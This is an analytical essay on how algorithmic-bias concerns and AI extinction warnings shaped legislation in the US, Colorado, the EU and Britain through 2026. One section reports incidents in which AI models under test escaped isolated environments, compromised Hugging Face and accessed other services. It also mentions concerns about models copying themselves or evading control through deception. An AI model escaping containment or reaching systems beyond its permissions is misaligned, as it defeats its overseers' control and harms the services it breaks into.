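The bill's sponsor, the Republican Representative Chaney, then changed his argument. He said the main trouble was that nobody could tell how much weight a tool gave to each factor, and "at a minimum we need to see inside the black box". The bill narrowly passed the committee, and Chaney agreed to amend it. The final version dropped the bias test and opened all documents about the tools to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets. Both chambers of the heavily Republican legislature passed it unanimously.

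Jeff Clayton, who ran a trade association for companies that insure bail, also helped to draft and amend the bill. Those companies lose business when courts release people without bail, and risk assessments make such releases easier. Clayton told the committee that transparency was the heart of the bill, whether or not anyone ever found a solution to racial bias. He may well have believed it, but his members would have gained from almost anything that made the tools harder to use.

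Jacobson and colleagues credit a lawsuit against Idaho, rather than ProPublica's investigation, with winning over some sceptics. The lawsuit concerned decisions about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, which the state had based partly on an algorithm. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union told the committee about the case. A local failure of the government's own software was apparently more persuasive than a claim about race, perhaps because legislators could object to it without taking a position on racial justice.

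In Kingdon's terms, the bias story helped supply a problem, but the proposal attached to it was unworkable and the politics were unfavourable. The sponsor saved the bill by replacing the problem with one that was easier to solve. The law still had some value. ProPublica needed a public records request and a lot of labour to test COMPAS from outside, and a law that makes the documents public makes such work easier, although it leaves the testing to anyone who has time to do it.

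### Hiring software in Illinois and New York

Illinois began with notice and consent, an easier problem than discrimination. In 2019 its legislature passed a bill, with support from both parties, requiring companies to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Representative Flowers, a Democrat, feared that notification alone would do nothing about discrimination while giving employers a justification for using the software.

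Two years later, legislators returned to the issue of bias with an amendment. Under it, companies that relied on AI alone to choose whom to interview in person had to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires. The amendment included no penalties, and one Republican supporter described it as dipping a toe in the water. A small group of Republicans still voted against it.

New York City tried to regulate bias directly with a law that its council passed in 2021 and the city began enforcing in July 2023. The law bars employers from using certain hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit results and tell candidates about the tool.

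In practice the audit is a piece of arithmetic. Suppose a tool selects 30 percent of the men who apply and 24 percent of the women. The auditor divides the lower rate by the higher one and reports an *impact ratio* of 0.8. The city requires the same calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of sex and race. But the law sets no ratio that a tool has to reach, so an employer can publish a terrible result and go on using it, as far as this law is concerned. (Other laws against discrimination still apply.)

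Public complaints that software treats women unfairly led to a rule that some employers must audit their hiring tools and publish a ratio. The audit would probably have caught Amazon's abandoned tool if the tool selected far fewer women than men, but it wouldn't show why, or whether the rejected women were as well qualified as the men. The city's rules cover only tools that largely determine a decision, such as those whose score outweighs every other criterion. An employer who says that a recruiter always makes the final choice may conclude that its tool isn't covered and publish nothing.

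### Facial recognition

City restrictions on facial recognition went further, because they didn't depend on a measure of fairness. In 2019, San Francisco barred its own agencies from using the technology, and several other American cities followed. *Gender Shades*, the audit of face-classification software, had made the technology's errors well known by then. But the bans are only partly a success for the bias story, because people also objected to being watched, and a ban addresses that objection even if the software is perfectly accurate.

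Colorado's 2022 law on facial recognition has a better-documented link to research on bias. It stopped schools and police from acquiring more of the software while a working group drew up a policy. Six academics gave evidence, much of it about accuracy and bias, and all six supported restrictions. Only two witnesses opposed the bill, one of them from the facial recognition company Clearview AI. Some Republicans voted for it, including vocal opponents of a law on bias in insurance that Colorado had passed the year before on a strict party-line vote.

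Jacobson and colleagues attribute the difference partly to who took part. In the insurance debate, ten industry associations faced twelve civil rights and consumer groups, and no academics were involved. In the facial recognition debate, the companies that made the software got little help from those that used it, and the state's police chiefs' association supported a pause. Four cases are too few to isolate the effect of any one factor. But it is hard to argue that the evidence of bias decided the outcome, since discrimination was the main issue in the insurance debate too.

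### The Blueprint and the EU AI Act

Popular accounts are easiest to find in the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the White House's science office published in October 2022 after asking for public comments on technologies such as facial recognition. One of its five principles was protection from algorithmic discrimination. As evidence, it cited the Reuters story about an Amazon hiring tool that penalised CVs containing the word "women's", and Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* on searches for "Black girls". The principle had no legal force, and the administration that took office in 2025 abandoned the approach.

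The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is binding. It classes software for hiring, credit and several other uses as high-risk, and requires its makers to examine their training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The act's preamble warns that recruitment software may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination against women and other groups. This closely resembles the Amazon story, though the preamble doesn't name the company. When the European Commission proposed the act in 2021, it cited a "plethora of ethical codes and principles" in support of its approach, in a passage that Schiff quotes. The guidelines may thus have brought concern about bias into European law, even though almost none of them were binding.

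These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. Under the proposal, they would apply to uses such as hiring from December 2027 at the latest.

### "Woke AI" and the end of Colorado's law

Colorado's 2024 act came closest to making concerns about algorithmic bias part of American law. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Businesses called it unworkable, attempts to amend it failed in 2025, and the state delayed its start until June 2026.

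Meanwhile the federal government began using the word "bias" differently. In January 2025, days after taking office, President Trump ordered that American AI should be free from "ideological bias". An order that July, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, required agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. It described diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to reliable AI. Its examples included a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, such as popes and America's founding fathers, when asked for pictures of them.

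The example was Google's Gemini, though the order didn't name it. Right-leaning news outlets had been complaining about Gemini since 2024. The order used a publicised failure much as the Blueprint had used Amazon's, but with a different victim and a different remedy. The complaint had some basis, because the pictures were wrong and Google's efforts against bias had probably caused the error. But a rule that makes chatbots politically neutral doesn't address the separate problem of biased software rejecting job applicants.

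A further order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws and singled out Colorado's, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Repeals And Replaces Its AI Act*. On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the Colorado act, and two weeks later the federal government asked to join the case. This was apparently the government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the December order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*.

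The Justice Department argued that the act itself discriminated, violating the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It objected that the act made companies prevent unintended differences in outcomes between races or sexes, while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

The argument has some basis, because equalising COMPAS's error rates meant that a flag no longer indicated the same risk for both races, and a court might well call that unequal treatment. But many remedies don't work this way. The fix for the hospital program was to predict health as well as cost, which doesn't require treating patients differently by race, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

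Polis signed a replacement law on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled on the question. The replacement had broad support from both parties, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. The table, based on Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), compares the two laws.

| | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Duty of reasonable care | No such duty, but existing anti-discrimination law covers decisions that software influenced |
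| Checking the system | Risk management programme and yearly impact assessment | Records kept for three years |
| Telling the state | Companies report to the attorney general within 90 days | No self-reporting |
| Telling the person | Required | Required, with an explanation within 30 days of an unfavourable decision |
| Putting it right | Correction and appeal | Correction of wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, review by a human |

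Colorado ended up with a law roughly like Idaho's from 2019. Its legislators kept the transparency requirements, which both parties could accept, and removed the duty to prevent unfair outcomes. The new law is still more useful to someone turned down for a flat or a job than Idaho's is to a defendant. It also voids contracts that would make someone else pay for a company's own discriminatory use of the software.

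The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Colorado can't enforce it straight away. Under a court order that both sides requested, the attorney general may not act on any violation that occurs before the court rules on xAI's request to block the law, or within 14 days after the ruling. The company doesn't have to file that request until 28 days after the state adopts its detailed rules. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that in late October the rules were still in draft and business groups were asking the attorney general to reconsider them. In the meantime, anyone who suspects discrimination can still sue under older civil rights laws.

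## How extinction warnings reached governments, and whether they displaced bias

Extinction warnings reached heads of government within weeks in 2023, while claims about biased software entered law slowly, one bill at a time. But the documents those governments later signed were mostly about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and hardly at all about a machine with the wrong goal.

### From the pause letter to Bletchley

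On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If they refused, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. The letter covered propaganda and lost jobs as well as nonhuman minds that might replace us, so people could sign it without accepting the paperclip argument. No leading laboratory paused. In April, however, a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU AI Act published a reply. They rejected the letter's "more alarmist statements" but agreed that powerful AI needed political attention, and asked for a world summit.

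OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, included housing discrimination in his list of AI's dangers. He also read out Altman's 2015 warning that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs and asked him about employment. Altman answered about jobs. When another witness pointed out that Altman hadn't named his worst fear, Altman said the industry could do significant harm to the world. He proposed an agency to license the most capable models, with tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape.

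Britain changed direction fastest. A government white paper of 29 March had made fairness one of its five principles for regulating AI, and mentioned existential risk only in passing. On 24 May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and their joint statement referred to risks ranging from disinformation to existential threats. AI scientists and company heads published their one-sentence statement on extinction six days later, so it can't have started the government's interest. Sunak responded by assuring people that the government was looking at the matter very carefully, and about a week later he announced a summit.

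In June his government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to run a new £100 million taskforce on advanced AI. Two months earlier, Hogarth had published an essay in the *Financial Times* urging a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI". The appointment gave someone who had warned of extinction a direct role in policy without his having to persuade voters first.

Price notes that extinction from AI came up in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament before the summit. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the one-sentence statement aloud in the Parliament. Sunak quoted it in a speech on 26 October, but only after talking about terrorists using AI to build chemical or biological weapons. He called loss of control over a superintelligence an unlikely and extreme case, and told people not to lose sleep over it.

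The summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They didn't mention extinction. They came closest to the paperclip argument when they mentioned problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent", but they didn't describe a misaligned machine seizing everything. A British discussion paper for the summit went further and covered future systems that might act to increase their own influence and reduce human control.

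Bias was a minor topic at Bletchley. The organisers had said beforehand that existing international processes were better suited to dealing with it, though one session covered it and the declaration mentions bias mitigation. More than 100 campaign groups, trade unions and experts complained that the organisers had marginalised the people most affected by AI. Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, made a similar point in London on the first day, asking whether it is not existential for a family when a father is wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition.

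Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes that week to test advanced models. The British institute planned to study weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, as well as biased outputs. Governments already had departments for weapons and cyberattacks, which may be why officials often interpreted general warnings about extinction as warnings about these more familiar dangers.

### The warnings of September 2026

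AI systems had escaped their makers' control several times by the time the subject returned to the top of the news in 2026. In late July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It later acknowledged that the models had accessed four other services. Anthropic disclosed three incidents involving its models and Meta disclosed one, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). More than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies signed a petition in late July for a mechanism to slow development, as Ghaffary reports in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*.

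When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, he accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that night, writing that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*). He considered the risk from present models low but worried about a superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves, according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). His concern is much closer to the paperclip argument than anything in the Bletchley Declaration is, because the danger comes from a very capable system whose goals its makers can't set.

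Executives were more specific about what might happen and when. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry-wide slowdown. He thought AI agents might be able to take over parts of the internet within six months to a year. Elon Musk and Altman supported him, and Altman also warned that one person or company could use an extremely powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else (Business Today, *AI doomsday fears return*, 2026). That danger doesn't require misalignment, since the AI would be doing what its owner wanted.

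Members of Congress from both parties reacted within days. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special session on AI, and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called the situation an emergency.

On 15 September the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon spoke one after the other at a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. The Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2023 pause letter, organised the event. Sanders talked about AI surpassing human intelligence and escaping control. Bannon said "We're not doomers", and wanted to expel Chinese nationals from American laboratories and restrict exchanges of chips and knowledge with China. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) found little agreement between them on how to regulate AI. Both opposed the AI companies, but they did not share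 a theory of how AI would cause a disaster.

Sanders and Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would permanently ban any system that exceeds human abilities across most domains or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies that broke the law could be dissolved, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

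The Sanders-Casar bill to ban artificial superintelligence is the most extreme official response to an extinction warning so far, but its sponsors cited several routes to catastrophe. Casar said that superintelligence could kill countless people if "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI" (quoted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*), and the sponsors also wanted to stop AI from developing biochemical weapons. The ban would depend on what a system can do and would not require proof that it has a wrong goal. The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

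President Trump had called concerns about AI's dangers a hoax, but on 29 September he signed an accord at the White House with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an independent auditor, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. They also agreed to try to stop their systems from hacking or accessing other systems "in unintended ways" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). The accord names cyber, biological and chemical risks and creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

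Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The signatories left open turning the accord's steps into law later. Like the governments at Bletchley, they wrote about concrete dangers, and their promise about unintended hacking was a response to an earlier incident.

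The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The text of the order, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, applies the new term to everything the old one covered. In official American usage, the term therefore now includes an ordinary program that ranks job applicants, and there is no separate name for the superintelligence that Bostrom defined in 2003 and Sanders wants to ban.

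### What the midterms were about

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to its clients, calls AI a newly prominent election issue and says candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. It doesn't list extinction or bias among the campaign concerns. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, is more doubtful about AI's importance, judging that AI didn't seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

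These accounts are compatible, because candidates can talk about an issue constantly without changing many votes. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) makes a stronger claim. It describes winning Democrats in Texas, Ohio, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania who used voters' unease about data centres, and notes that Musk spent roughly $224 million on Republicans in Texas, who lost nearly every statewide race. But in a wave that large, many of the same Democrats might have won without mentioning data centres. Three weeks before the vote, a telecom policy expert quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026) predicted that most voters would care more about whether they could afford eggs.

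Ballot measures are better evidence, since people voted on the issue itself. The vast majority of measures to restrict data centres passed, although 21 of those that passed were in Ohio (Cato Institute, *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, 2026). The results show opposition to large buildings that use a lot of electricity, and people could vote for the measures without having heard an extinction warning.

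The elections were largely about issues other than extinction, but they may still help extinction-related legislation if politicians believe that voters punished the AI industry. Blair Levin, another expert quoted by Broadband Breakfast, had said that politicians would draw this conclusion if Sherrod Brown won in Ohio and Governor Greg Abbott lost in Texas, and both happened. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) predicts that bills on the safety of the most advanced models will gain momentum, but most would need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature.

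### Did extinction displace bias?

In the main cases, government measures against algorithmic bias did not consistently shrink as extinction warnings gained influence. We would expect them to have shrunk if the warnings had displaced concern about bias.

| Date | Government action | Extinction and other catastrophic risks | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | US executive order | Reporting duties added | Civil rights measures added |
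| 2023–2024 | Final negotiations on the EU AI Act | Duties added for the most capable models | Duties kept |
| January 2025 | Repeal of the US order | Removed | Removed |
| February 2025 | Change to the British institute | Security risks kept | Dropped |
| 2025–2026 | American state laws | California's law passed and copied | Colorado's law repealed |

President Biden signed his executive order on AI two days before Bletchley. It required companies training the largest models to tell the government about their safety tests, and it singled out models that might help people make weapons of mass destruction, carry out powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. Its civil rights section directed the attorney general to report on AI in sentencing, bail and policing, and the housing department to write guidance on software that screens tenants. In March 2024 the White House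 budget office required agencies to check for discrimination in AI systems that affect people's rights. Measures against bias therefore grew during the months when extinction warnings were most prominent in Washington.

(A film may have had some influence on the order. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI and found plenty more to worry about. It is rare to have an official say this about a story, although the film's machine is a schemer and not a paperclip maximizer.)

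In Europe, too, negotiators kept the AI Act's requirements on bias when they added rules for general-purpose models in 2023. The act's preamble lists harmful bias among the risks from the most capable models, along with weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves and alignment problems.

A later European document fits the displacement hypothesis better. Experts wrote a code of practice to help companies follow the new rules, and an early draft included large-scale discrimination among the main risks companies should assess. The final version, published in July 2025, lists four main risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Companies still have to consider risks to fundamental rights, but discrimination is no longer listed as a main risk.

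The most abrupt policy change in the United States resulted from a change of government. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, as Transformer had predicted after the election. He removed both the reporting duties and the civil rights measures, so neither extinction risk nor bias gained at the other's expense.

Britain looks like the strongest example of extinction warnings displacing concern about bias. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government's examples of serious risks were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute had once planned to test for biased outputs, so the government narrowed its remit at the expense of work on bias.

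The timing doesn't support the idea that extinction warnings displaced bias, though, because concern about extinction wasn't growing in early 2025. The organisers of February's international summit in Paris had called it an "Action" summit, not a safety summit, and the US vice president, JD Vance, said there that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety. Americans were also less worried about extinction than in 2023, and Britain's new list of dangers doesn't mention it. National security displaced bias and, to some extent, extinction.

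The change of government in Washington is a better explanation than Britain's own, since Labour, which replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, would hardly be expected to care less about discrimination. Republicans had accused people working on AI safety of wanting censorship, and a promise to stay out of bias and free speech looks like an answer to them. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute too, and told it to concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The following month it told the institute's parent agency to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk. WilmerHale reports that the American institute has since been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

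Government spending offers some evidence that extinction warnings displaced bias. In October 2023, while the British taskforce had £100 million for advanced AI, the government launched a competition offering up to £400,000 for ways to reduce bias in AI systems, a 250th of the taskforce's funding. The comparison leaves out whatever regulators and universities were spending on bias, and the £100 million also paid for work on weapons and cyberattacks. The gap does suggest that ministers found extinction more urgent than bias, but it does not establish that they would have spent more on bias if nobody had warned them about extinction.

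The contrast between American states is the strongest recent sign that extinction warnings have displaced concern about bias. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. Colorado's act against algorithmic discrimination never took effect. WilmerHale's list of federal AI bills to expect in 2027 covers model safety, "kill switches", children, jobs and electricity costs, but not discrimination. The firm expects lawmakers to ask about bias testing mainly where a model's bias matches a foreign government's propaganda.

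Industry lobbying explains the California and Colorado laws better than the idea that extinction warnings displaced concern about bias. California's legislature had passed a stronger safety bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid catastrophic harm and to be able to shut down their models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after heavy opposition from technology companies. The state's 2025 law kept the transparency requirements but dropped the duty of care. Colorado did much the same when it replaced its bias law, so the laws on both subjects lost the obligations that businesses most disliked. California's remaining requirements were easier for companies to accept, and they applied to far fewer companies than a law covering everyone who uses software to hire or lend.

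Campaigners on both subjects also shared an interest in protecting state AI laws. In mid-2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing these laws, which would have blocked rules on both discrimination and catastrophic risk. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recalls its author complaining, less than 24 hours before the proposal collapsed, that the AI safety movement lost every major policy fight. The Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1.

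### Who gains from extinction warnings?

Bender, Hanna and other critics say that extinction talk makes AI companies look important. The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group that studies the industry's power, made a related complaint. It called artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans at most tasks, "the argument to end all other arguments", because such a vast goal takes priority over everything else. The complaint is about promises as much as warnings, but a government that expects AI to save or destroy the world may well be slow to worry about hiring software.

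Critics can find more evidence in how companies used their access to governments. Altman asked senators for a licensing agency in May 2023, but in 2022 OpenAI had lobbied European Union officials to weaken parts of the planned AI Act, as *Time* reported in June 2023. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* calls such policy promises fickle, noting that companies spent 2023 insisting they firmly favoured regulation.

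The usual reply is that companies opposed binding safety bills, which is odd if their warnings were meant to win rules that would shut out rivals. The best example is SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have burdened the largest companies and spared most of their small competitors.

This answers the charge that companies want regulation that favours them, but not the charge that they want the prestige of a dangerous product without any regulation. The White House accord fits the second charge rather well. After weeks of warnings that their technology might kill everyone, the companies got a voluntary agreement and the president's support for more data centres. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat quoted by Common Dreams, sees a corrupt bargain in which technology investors backed Trump in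 return for "a free hand on AI policy". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who signed the accord, gave $25 million with his wife to a pro-Trump political committee in 2025. But donations don't prove a bargain, and they would help explain inaction on extinction risk just as well as inaction on bias.

The warnings from employees are much harder to explain as marketing. Coxon resigned before making his. Staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly endorsed the Sanders bill, which would stop their employers from building the AI they are racing to build and imprison people for making it. Ghaffary notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were about to sell shares to the public. Some investors may find a dangerous product impressive, but endorsing prison terms for the people who make it would be a poor way to attract them.

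Lobbying and campaign spending also make it difficult to treat the industry as one interest. Meta, which was not known for warning about extinction, spent $5.8 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2025, about three times as much as Anthropic and OpenAI combined, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. Leading the Future, an industry-funded campaign group with more than $100 million, chose as its first target Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind that state's AI safety bill (Weigel, 2025, *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*). Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped to fund the group. Bores lost his primary for Congress in 2026. A rival group, Public First, supports stricter rules and has ties to Anthropic, which had also endorsed California's 2025 law. Critics can still say that Anthropic favours rules it would find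 easy to follow, but its money and Brockman's went to opposing sides.
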